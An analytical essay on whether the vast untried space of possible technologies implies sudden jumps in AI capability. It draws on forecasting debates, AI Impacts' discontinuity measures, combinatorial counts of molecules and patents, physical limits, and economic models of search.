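# The argument that most possible technologies are still undiscovered, and what it says about sudden jumps in AI capability

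## What does the argument say, and what counts as a jump?

The unexplored-space argument starts from the premise that humanity has tried only a tiny part of what the laws of physics allow. If so, technologies far better than today's are possible, and someone could find one suddenly. In artificial intelligence (AI), this would mean that a system much more capable than its predecessors could appear with little warning. Critics answer that most of what was possible in every field has always been untried, yet progress has mostly been gradual.

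The argument has no single founding text, and it is easier to judge with its steps laid out:

1. The space of possible technologies is vast. This space contains everything that anyone could build under the laws of physics, whether or not anyone has thought of it.
2. Humanity has tried very little of it.
3. The untried part contains things far better than the best that now exist. There is, in other words, a lot of headroom, meaning distance between the best existing technology and the best that physics allows.
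4. People can reach some of those better things soon, and in few steps.

Therefore, sudden large advances are likely.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what is possible. Only premise 4 is about getting there, and it is a much stronger claim. A nuclear reactor was physically possible in the Bronze Age, so a smith who believed the first three premises would have been right, but he would have been wrong to expect a reactor in his lifetime. He could have hoped for an improvement within the adjacent possible, the inventions that people can reach in one step from what already exists, such as a hotter furnace or a harder alloy. Similarly, the technologies one step from ours may be fairly ordinary even if the whole space contains many extraordinary ones.

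Few people try to work out how many steps away a given technology is, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complains in its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. A nuclear weapon is presumably much harder to develop than an axe, yet people who discuss advanced nanotechnology or self-replicating space probes rarely estimate how hard those would be. The essay proposes that researchers pick one technology, define it concretely, state their assumptions about the AI available, and work from there. Without such work, premise 4 is mostly a guess.

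The conclusion also has a weak version, that nobody can rule out sudden large advances, and a strong version, that such advances are probable. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance to an enormous leap in AI over the next five years accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. The weak version still has some practical importance, since people insure against events less likely than that 3% chance. It follows as long as premise 4 *might* be true, whereas the strong version needs premise 4 to be probably true. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 4 and the strong version.

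The transcript *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021) records a long online debate on this point among AI researchers and forecasters. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thought that someone might well find a path to powerful AI that is shorter than the industry's and very different. He argued that even a perfectly efficient market can fail to anticipate a fact about physics that nobody has discovered. He also saw no physical mechanism that would force the first version of a technology to be feeble, because "impact" is not a physical property. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued from the record of crowded fields that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that large rewards draw in more people to do it. So the more people have already searched an area, the more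 confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot more effort.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended a position like Christiano's with base rates, which are how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. His example was the claim that Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her home, when all we know about her is that the home is in the United States. Few people do this, so a probability under 10% is reasonable until we learn something like the fact that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah started at about 5% for a sudden leap in AI, and he saw nothing specific to AI that justified changing that figure much.

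Bensinger replied, in effect, that Shah had chosen the wrong reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. A customer already in a bookshop should not worry that most shops sell no books. Similarly, Bensinger thought the modest debuts of the steam engine and the telescope were almost no evidence about machines with general intelligence, because humans have already taken over the world using general intelligence.

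Shah conceded that ordinary base rates become harder to use if general intelligence differs from present AI in the way that a nuclear bomb differs from gunpowder, by drawing on "totally new physics". He doubted that it does. This is a question about intelligence and current AI systems, and the size of the space of possible technologies does not help to answer it. Anyone arguing for the strong conclusion therefore needs other evidence.

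Critics also say the argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would establish things known to be false. One example is a common creationist argument that Gyges describes in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists count the possible arrangements of amino acids in a protein, observe that a vanishingly small fraction of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found those, although it did. Believers in sudden leaps draw the opposite conclusion from a huge space, that the search will succeed, but like the creationists they leave out how the search moves through the space.

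### Measuring a jump

Estimating a base rate for jumps requires a definition of a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasts, gives one in its overview *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work.) The overview defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

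AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group does the sum. For a measure that has been rising in a straight line, it comes to this:

*size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last value*

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a return to trend from counting as a jump. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the formula gives zero. For exponential trends, the calculation uses growth factors instead. A measure that normally doubles every two years and then rises eightfold in one year has made six years of progress in one, a discontinuity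 of five years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it represents at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with a well-formed trend, rather than being one more scattered point in sparse or noisy data.

Computer chess is an example of a small jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and rates them in Elo points, a scale calculated from game results. In the overview, AI Impacts read the record of the best program as showing a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. A later AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts it at four years and dates it to 2008. Either way, the jump stands out in an otherwise very regular trend but is well short of the ten years needed to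 count as even moderate.

The change in the figure shows how much it depends on judgment. Someone has to choose which past data to use and what kind of curve to fit, and these choices can greatly change the result. If one expected ships to grow exponentially, the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of only 11 or 13 years when it fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising, to the earlier ships. The same problem arises with the world economy. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay, points out that output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, and that the Industrial Revolution is a steep stretch of that curve. On the scale of millennia, it also looks like a sudden burst of growth. The essay reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth and calls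 a steep part of a single trend "continuous, but fast".

Measuring jumps in years of past progress makes it possible to compare bridges with batteries, but it is a poor guide to how much a jump matters. If a measure has been growing by 1% a year, a "large" discontinuity of 100 years multiplies it by about 2.7. If it has been doubling every year, a discontinuity of five years multiplies it by 32, yet AI Impacts would not record that as even moderate. AI is a fast-moving field, so a jump there could be alarming even if it equals only a few years of past progress.

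Some measures have to be excluded. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because there had been no earlier progress, the jump was worth infinitely many years of progress, but it was of no interest. The same thing happens once with every measure that starts at zero. The formula cannot handle these cases anyway, because AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. The group also excludes measures that someone could contrive to contain a jump, and measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

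This exclusion might seem to rule out the very technologies that the unexplored-space argument is about, since a radically new technology is always the first of its kind. AI Impacts replies that an important new technology should also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving. We learn little from the first scooter as such, but a scooter that transformed travel would show up in miles of transport per dollar. Likewise, an AI with a new ability that overturned the economy would suddenly change how well its owners turned resources into profit. The reply seems right to me as a general rule, though the group admits that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures when unusual technologies arrived.

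### Sudden in time, or sudden for the effort

The jump in the Swedish association's chess record came partly from better software and partly from more computing power. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had just overtaken its predecessor, and the association had also moved some of the programs to a faster computer. According to an analysis that AI Impacts quotes, the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. The jump on this list was larger than the jump on other lists, which had not changed their hardware, by roughly the same amount.

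A sudden rise in AI capability may or may not come with a sudden rise in the inputs to AI progress, which are computing power, data and research effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety planning on this distinction. They assume that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with the inputs, without large jumps, but they make no such assumption about growth over calendar time.

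Progress can jump relative to calendar time without jumping relative to research effort. Suppose a laboratory's score on some broad test rises by one point for every hundred researcher-years of work. With a hundred researchers, it has gained one point a year for two decades. Then AI systems take over much of the research, and the laboratory does a thousand researcher-years of work in one year, which raises the score by ten points. That is ten years of progress in one, a discontinuity of nine years (or of eighteen, if nobody measures the score until the end of the second year). The score still rises in a straight line when plotted against researcher-years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a speed-up of the same size over a longer period, under the heading "A century in a decade".

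Shah and colleagues think something like this could happen once AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. They see a significant chance that capabilities would then jump sharply over calendar time, but they would still count the change as continuous because research effort would have jumped too. They care about the inputs because, if capabilities follow them, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the next. This is only limited reassurance, since laws and institutions adapt on calendar time. Shah and colleagues also accept that safety work would fall behind unless AI did much of it.

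By itself, the unexplored-space argument predicts a jump relative to inputs. Under premise 4, a modest amount of further effort could turn up something enormously better, such as a training method that gets far more out of the same computers and data. Faster research could also lead to sudden change, without any single large discovery.

The claim that AI capabilities grow continuously relative to inputs becomes almost empty if new methods count as inputs, because capabilities will then look smooth however brilliant a method is. Researchers often list algorithmic progress, which means using better methods to get the same AI performance from less computing power, among the inputs. Shah and colleagues do so too when they discuss what has driven AI so far, but their statement of the assumption avoids the problem by naming research effort instead. A breakthrough that took little research effort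 would then be a real exception, and they discuss two ways one could occur. A paradigm shift, a change to a basically different way of building AI, might bring a new rate of progress and make the historical base rate irrelevant. A radically different training technique within the present paradigm might also start well above the existing trend. They consider this second possibility unlikely but do not rule it out, so they accept the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

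## How much of what is possible has humanity found?

People usually argue from arithmetic that the space of possible technologies is vast and that humanity has tried very little of it. A modest number of ingredients can combine in so many ways that nobody could have tried more than a small fraction. But we can't tell from the number of untried combinations whether they include much better technologies than the ones we have.

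### Counting combinations

One well-known calculation comes from Paul Romer, in *Economic Growth*, an encyclopedia article. Romer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on how ideas drive growth, asked how many recipes chemists could make by mixing four chemical elements. There are about 100 elements, so he counted the choices of four like this:

*100 × 99 × 98 × 97 ≈ 94 million*

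Chemists can mix each set of four elements in different proportions, such as 6 parts of the first element to 2, 1 and 7 parts of the others. If the proportions are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the smallest is always 1, there are about 3,500 possible combinations. Multiplying that by the number of ways to choose the four elements gives about 330 billion recipes. Testing them all at 1,000 a day would take nearly a million years.

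The calculation counts every group of four elements 24 times, an error that remains in a later edition of the article, Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. It treats copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen as a different choice from oxygen, barium, yttrium and copper, but the order doesn't matter because the proportions already specify how much of each element to use. Dividing by 24 leaves about 13.5 billion recipes and 37,000 years of testing.

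Romer's point still holds after the correction, because he also left out mixtures of five or more elements and differences in temperature and pressure, which would multiply the total again. But this set of recipes no longer looks hopelessly large, since robots testing a million a day would finish it in 37 years.

In medicinal chemistry, the usual estimate for the number of possible drug-like molecules is 10⁶⁰, according to *Lost in chemical space?*, a paper on mapping molecules. CAS, an organisation that catalogues disclosed chemical substances, lists more than 300 million. On that estimate, the whole catalogue equals about 3 molecules for every 10⁵² possible drug-like ones.

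The same paper mentions estimates ranging from 3.4 billion to 10²⁰⁰. *A physicochemical descriptor-based scoring scheme for effective and rapid filtering* explains that they differ so much because chemists disagree about what to count. Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek (2013), in *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data*, tried to count only realistic molecules that someone could make one day. They extrapolated from a computer-generated list of smaller molecules and arrived at about 10³³.

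| Estimate | What it counts | Possible molecules | Share that 300 million would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogata and colleagues | Combinations of molecules already known to bind to proteins | 10⁸ to 10¹⁹ | From all of them to 3 in 10¹¹ |
| Ertl | Molecules that chemists could make with the methods of the time | 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ | 3 in 10¹² to 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| Polishchuk and colleagues | Realistic drug-like molecules of up to 36 atoms, ignoring hydrogen | 10³³ | 3 in 10²⁵ |
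| Bohacek and colleagues | Molecules of up to 30 carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur atoms | 10⁶⁰ | 3 in 10⁵² |

These shares overstate how much humanity has found, because many substances in the catalogue are not drug-like. Even so, only the low end of the first row would mean that chemists had covered much of the space. The exact totals are unreliable. A recent review, *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence*, puts the number of molecules with up to about 30 atoms at 10²⁰ to 10²⁴, whereas Bohacek and colleagues estimated 10⁶⁰ for molecules of about that size.

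Proteins are the most extreme case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a short chain of 100 units has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A collection of these chains with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ different sequences, according to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*. *CoLiDe*, a paper on designing protein libraries, repeats an estimate that life on Earth uses only about 10¹⁵ sequences.

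*How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* (Dryden, Thomson and White, 2008) nevertheless argues that evolution may already have tried everything that matters, because one can swap most of the amino acids in a protein without changing what it does. If all that matters about each amino acid is whether it attracts or repels water, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different chains of 100 amino acids. If only the 33 or so amino acids on the protein's surface matter, the number falls to 2³³, or about 10¹⁰.

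Dryden and colleagues compare these totals with the number of sequences that life could have tried. The Earth has about 10³⁰ bacteria with up to 10⁴ genes each. If every gene were unique and changed completely every year for four billion years, bacteria would have tried 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. This assumption is deliberately extravagant, to give an upper limit. Their lower limit of 4 × 10²¹ is more than enough to cover the smallest version of the space, but it covers only about three billionths of the 10³⁰ version. The numbers can therefore be read as showing that life has explored everything or almost nothing.

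The same difficulty affects technology in general. A steam engine with one extra scratch is a different arrangement of atoms, so a count of everything physics allows would include it separately. An inventor cares about how many *usefully different* things are possible, and nobody has a good way to count those. It seems very likely that humanity has tried only a small part of them too, but figures like 10¹³⁰ exaggerate how much is missing.

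### How inventors have searched so far

Inventions are harder to describe as combinations than molecules and proteins are, but Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) did so in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, using US patent records from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new about each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000. One code, for example, stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing devices. Youn and colleagues treated each code as a building block and each patent's set of codes as a combination. They found that 77% of patents had at least two codes.

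Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept appearing. Over the full two centuries, about 60% of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used.

A set of 161,000 codes allows about 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion groups of three, but there are only millions of patents. Youn and colleagues found that this gap had widened over time because inventors now combine more codes per patent than they used to. Some of the unpatented combinations must be things nobody would want, and they mention exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes as examples.

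The 40% rate of reuse is the most informative result here, because inventors searching at random would repeat combinations far less often. If there were a million possible combinations and inventors had already used 10,000 of them, a random pick would hit a used one only 1% of the time. Youn and colleagues use the same two figures slightly differently and estimate the chance of a repeat at about 1 in 10,000.

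Inventors also tend to combine closely related technologies when they do something new. The patent office groups its codes into 474 broad classes, and by 2010 about half of all patents with several codes had all of them in a single class. Of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, 20 were in one class, which suggests that an invention can be a breakthrough without combining distant technologies.

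The slowdown in new codes may partly reflect how patents are classified. When the patent office creates a code, its examiners also apply it to older patents that fit, so a code created in 1990 can seem to have appeared in 1860. This would make the nineteenth century look more original than it was and later periods less so. It probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) reports that new ingredients appear ever more slowly in various domains.

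A bigger limitation here is that the patent data don't measure quality, as Youn and colleagues acknowledge. A patent on a better paper clip counts as much as one on the transistor. The data support the claim that most combinations are untried, but they don't show how good those combinations are.

### Rare, clustered and one step away

In a few cases, experimenters have measured how many combinations work. One case is RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Some RNA chains, called ribozymes, speed up chemical reactions. According to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, only about one random chain in 10¹² or 10¹³ works as a ribozyme of certain well-studied kinds. But a typical experiment starts with about 10¹⁵ random chains, so 100 to 1,000 of them should work. The experimenters can then pick these out and copy them.

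A success rate of one in a trillion is enough if a single test tube holds a thousand trillion attempts, but it would be hopeless for people who have to build and test one engine at a time. How soon someone finds the good part of a space depends on how common the good things are and how much time and material each attempt takes.

How much a search finds also depends on whether the good things lie close together. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes the biologist John Maynard Smith's argument that natural selection can work only if functional proteins have other functional proteins as neighbours, so that evolution can move from one to the next by small changes. Protein engineers rely on the same fact. They start with a protein that does the desired job weakly, test variants of it, and keep the best. Neither they nor evolution had to search most of the 10¹³⁰ sequences, which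 creationists overlook in their argument about amino acids.

Romer's own example of a lucky find fits this pattern. Before his calculation, he tells of chemists who mixed elements to see what would happen and discovered a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that carries electricity without resistance at surprisingly high temperatures. He describes it as one of hundreds of compounds found this way. The discoverers did not need billions of attempts, because they were not choosing at random. They started from a similar superconductor that other researchers had found the year before, and replaced its lanthanum with yttrium, a chemically similar element.

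The idea of the adjacent possible comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) illustrates it with the Space Shuttle, which nobody could have built before rockets existed, however useful it would have been.

The adjacent possible is a looser concept than it sounds. Steel and colleagues also say that it included the Space Shuttle in the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was still trying to get rockets to work. The Shuttle did not fly until 1981, and it needed computers and heat-resistant materials that Goddard did not have. If that counts as one step, a step can take most of a lifetime. The concept can help explain sudden advances only if a step is something people could do with the parts and knowledge they already have.

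Even on this stricter reading, the adjacent possible is large. The 13 billion pairs of patent codes all combine parts that already exist, and one more building block would add another 161,000 pairs. In the model that Steel and colleagues build from this idea, the number of inventions grows slowly for a long time and then explosively, though a large number of inventions need not include any great ones. Requiring new technologies to build on old ones rules out most of what physics allows, but it still leaves far more combinations than anyone could test. An excellent technology could be among them, but inventors are unlikely to notice it unless it is close to something that already works or they have a theory that points to it.

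*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such combinations seldom arise without warning. It finds statistical signs in patents that two technologies will be combined, some as early as two decades in advance. These signs are visible only across the whole population of patents, so they might not warn of one exceptional invention.

### How far technology is from the physical limits

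Physics can sometimes show that much better technologies are possible. If a law of nature limits some measure of performance, engineers can compare that limit with the best existing machine to calculate how much room for improvement remains.

Computing has a great deal of it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature, which is about 300 kelvin, this comes to:

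*1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit*

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is some 240 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The room for improvement is smaller than this suggests, since each operation involves many bits. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. But the limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer that erased nothing could in principle use even less energy.

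The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much computing a one-kilogram computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. His answer, quoted in *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017), was 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits. The laptops of Lloyd's day managed about 10¹⁰ operations a second on 10¹⁰ bits. If computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, doubling in power about every two years, they would reach the limit in about 250 years.

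Lloyd's figure is a very loose limit. He assumed that the computer's whole mass could be turned into energy and used for computation, and nobody knows how to build such a machine. The review *Limits to computation* describes how engineers have got around some theoretical limits, but it also warns that difficulties with new technologies may point to limits nobody has identified yet. The distance to a theoretical limit is therefore an upper bound on the improvement achievable in practice, and sometimes a poor guide to it.

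Living things are better evidence in one respect, because they exist. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what one H100 uses, so we know that physics allows human intelligence at that power. Romer makes a similar point about the cow, which he describes as an ideal chemical refinery. It is smaller than a car, finds its own raw materials, repairs itself, builds its own replacement and needs hardly any supervision. He argues that if undirected evolution could produce the cow, there must be an unimaginable number of other valuable structures left for us to find.

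Inferring an unimaginable number of remarkable possibilities from one cow is somewhat hasty. A cow or a brain proves that at least one remarkable thing is possible, and it would be odd if evolution had happened to find the only one. Such examples make it nearly certain that technology has room to improve, but they are little evidence of how quickly anyone could improve it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the cow, and humans have long known about brains without being able to build one.

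The brain is a more useful comparison for AI than Landauer's limit, because much of the possible improvement would come from better methods, and physics has no simple formula for how far methods can improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* therefore treats the limits on software separately from those on chips.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The book includes a story that ends with a superintelligence pushing its technology to the limits of what is physically possible. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, they say that the exact technologies are speculative, but they think it is "an easier call" that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits in the distant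 future.

This prediction is reasonable, because we can be confident about where a process will end without knowing its path, as with water running down a hill. But it assumes a superintelligence that already exists and keeps improving its tools, so it doesn't help us judge whether people will find a sudden route to such a system. The same reasoning would apply if every technology took centuries to approach its limit.

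### Are many technologies already near their ceilings?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks that people overestimate how much technology can still improve. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he points out that electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient and that the best solar panels exceed 40%. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, so however many designs remain untried, the motors can do at most 11% more work with the same electricity, and the panels can produce at most two and a half times as much power from the same sunlight.

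In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding adds that advanced designs should become more alike as they approach the same physical limits. On this view, a vast space of possible designs may contain only a narrow set of best ones, and humanity may already be close to some of them. He allows that physicists may have missed some potential for progress, but expects people would eventually find and exhaust that too.

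Splitting Infinity's blog essay *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* gives a broader version of this view. It describes innovation as mostly trying things in the real world until something is good enough. After that, further attempts aren't worth the effort, so people stop. Nobody does much research on cups, and brewers and bakers still use methods their predecessors centuries ago would recognise. The essay predicts that the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from the nitrogen in air, will remain the best method for the foreseeable future.

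Vinding's ceilings differ in kind from the essay's. A motor that is 90% efficient is near a physical limit. The essay's examples are mostly of people giving up because the search is no longer worthwhile. Chemists know many ways to make titanium, for example, but none of the others can compete with the current one on cost. This sort of ceiling can lift if experiments become cheaper or prices change. Fertiliser may be another such case. Some soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form without the high heat and pressure of a Haber-Bosch plant, so other methods are possible, even if none is cheaper yet. According to the essay, there is still a lot of room for improvement.

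Engines are a good test of the stronger claim about physical ceilings. Fossil-fuel and nuclear power plants turn 30–40% of their heat into useful energy, and car engines manage 15–25%, according to Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), by the physicist Tom Murphy. The laws of thermodynamics set the maximum:

*maximum efficiency = (hot temperature − cold temperature) ÷ hot temperature*

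Vinding is right about engines. A power plant with steam at 850 kelvin and cooling water at 300 kelvin can be at most about 65% efficient, so a plant that reaches 40% can improve by a factor of about 1.6 unless its operators make the steam hotter. A car engine at 20% can improve at most fivefold, and that would take perfect efficiency, which is impossible.

He is less obviously right about transport. When a 1,500-kilogram car carries a 75-kilogram driver, the car makes up about 95% of the total mass, so most of the engine's useful work goes into moving the car. If the purpose is to move the driver, a lighter vehicle leaves much more room for improvement than a better engine. A driver who is travelling only to attend a meeting could join by video call, which uses hardly any energy by comparison.

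The speed of signals is an even clearer case. Radio has carried messages at the speed of light since the 1890s, and physics as we know it allows nothing faster. A signal from London needs at least 19 milliseconds to reach New York, and light in an optical fibre takes about 28, so it could get there at most 1.5 times faster. Yet speed alone would have been a poor guide in 1900 to how much communication could still improve, because capacity had far more room to improve. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 carried about eight words a minute, while modern cables carry hundreds of terabits a second, more than ten trillion times as much.

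So a technology can reach its limit on one measure and still get better at what people use it for. Vinding's examples are good evidence that many components cannot improve much. They are weaker evidence about whole technologies, and they don't cover computing, where his own essay cites Lloyd's gap of about forty powers of ten.

The relevant limit may also not be the one people have in mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives nuclear weapons as an example in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Someone who knew everything about chemical explosives but nothing about nuclear physics would find it absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, predicted that the bomb would never go off.

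Nielsen suspects that experience of this kind explains part of the disagreement about future technology. He writes that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter and many economists do not, but that physicists and chemists often have equally poor intuitions about scarcity. Nielsen chose the nuclear example because it was surprising, and we can't infer from one such example how many comparable surprises remain.

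### Designing what nobody can build yet

People can sometimes use known physics to show that an untried machine would work long before anyone can build it. This practice, called exploratory engineering, gives more specific evidence of headroom than counting possibilities does, because it identifies a particular machine that would be better than existing ones.

Epoch AI gives two successful examples in its July 2026 essay, which calls for more work of this kind. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for the motion of rockets to argue that they could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The equation is:

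*gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)*

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so a rocket needs to weigh about 12 times as much with its fuel as without it. This is difficult but conceivable, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, the ratio is about 73,000 to 1. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kinds of rocket were worth investigating. The first rocket reached space 41 years later.

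The second example is Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites, which Epoch AI puts about 19 years ahead of its time. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears to stay fixed in the sky. Clarke saw that three of them could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He got the orbit right, but he pictured space stations with crews. It was easier to foresee that such satellites were possible than how engineers would build them, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

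Epoch AI recommends building assumptions about advanced AI into such a design, but knows of only one public study that does so. In that study, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

By its own account, the essay uses historical examples selected to make its point, and the record might look much worse if all the failures were visible. This is a serious weakness, and it is hard to fix because a design that nobody has built is not necessarily a failure. For example, engineers published a design for self-replicating space probes in the 1980s. No such probe exists, but the design may be either impossible or just early. Epoch AI replies that exploratory engineers have an easier job than forecasters, since they only have to show that a plausible path exists given enough resources,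 not when anyone will follow it.

Exploratory engineering is good at showing that better technology is possible, but poor at showing that a leap is near. Rockets and satellites arrived decades after someone had worked out and published the physics. The method is also least useful for the most surprising discoveries. In 1903, Tsiolkovsky could assess liquid-fuelled rockets because he knew how they would get their energy, but no one could have assessed an atomic bomb because physicists had not yet discovered the atomic nucleus.

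## When does a large unexplored space produce sudden gains?

A huge space full of better technologies can still produce slow progress, as a simple model of invention shows. Suppose researchers pick designs at random, test them one at a time, and keep the best one so far. Each test is a draw from a probability distribution, which specifies how common designs of each quality are. This distribution determines how fast we should expect the best design to improve as researchers test more of them.

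### Keeping the best of many draws

After 999 tests, the chance that the next design beats all the others is 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 designs is equally likely to be the best. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves this more generally: after a large number of draws, K, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. He compares it to the chance of a record temperature in Palo Alto after K days of readings. A million draws produce about 14 records on average, and the next 999 million produce only about 7 more.

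This rule does not depend on the number of untried designs. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of 10 million. A chemist who tests a million molecules should expect the same best result whether there are 10³³ possible molecules or 10⁶⁰, as long as good ones are equally common in both.

How much each record improves on the last depends on how quickly designs become rarer as their quality rises in the upper tail of the distribution.

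Sometimes quality has a ceiling. If designs are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of 99 trials scores 99 on average, and the best of 199 scores 99.5. Doubling the trials cuts the remaining gap by about half, but once the best score is 99, more trials can add at most one point.

In other cases there is no ceiling but the tail is thin, so that results far better than the usual are vanishingly rare. The standard example is the exponential distribution, in which designs become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of quality. The average score of the best design after N trials is:

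*average best ≈ ln N + 0.58*

A million trials give about 14.4 and a billion give about 21.3, so a thousandfold increase in effort adds 6.9 units. Each new record beats the last by one unit on average, however high the last one was. The percentage improvements therefore shrink as the technology gets better.

In this case, a lot of room for improvement can be of little use. The best of 10⁶⁰ designs would score about 139, nearly ten times as much as the best of a million. But going from a million designs tried to a billion would close less than 6% of the gap between those two scores.

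With a heavy tail, results far better than usual are merely uncommon. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, designs twice as good are four times rarer and designs ten times as good are a hundred times rarer, whatever the starting quality. The best result grows with the square root of the number of trials, so going from a million trials to a billion multiplies it by about 32. A new record has a 1% chance of being at least ten times as good as the last one. With an exponent of 1, which gives a heavier tail, the chance is 10%.

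According to a formula in *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on growth theory, each new record in a Pareto distribution beats the last by an average of 1 ÷ (exponent − 1), or 100% when the exponent is 2. A few very large improvements raise this average. Half of all records improve on the previous best by less than 41%, but one in four at least doubles it. With the exponential tail, a new record has only about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of doubling a previous best of 14.4.

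A field with a heavy tail can still have a smooth history. If the exponent is 2, a million trials produce so few records that there is an 87% chance none is ten times as good as the previous record. People in such a field could easily conclude that leaps do not happen there.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, which does not show how much larger the improvements are with a heavy tail than with a thin one. Suppose the total number of trials doubles every ten years. With either the exponential tail or the Pareto tail, one record in a hundred is then worth at least 66 years of progress at the trend rate, before subtracting the years since the last record. A record of that size improves the best score by a third with the exponential tail, from 14.4 to about 19, but makes the technology ten times better with the Pareto tail.

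### How economists explain steady growth

Economists have used this model to explain why economies grow so steadily. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) asked why the number of patents a year and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades, even though research employment had risen sixfold.

In Kortum's model, each idea is a random draw, and only an idea that beats the current best earns a patent. Since the chance of a record falls as 1/K, researchers have to make more and more draws for each patent. If the total number of draws grows by a constant percentage every year, patents arrive at a constant rate. For productivity to grow steadily as well, each patent has to bring the same percentage improvement on average. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum derives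 from this requirement that the tail must be Pareto. The growth rate is then:

*growth in productivity = growth in total draws ÷ exponent*

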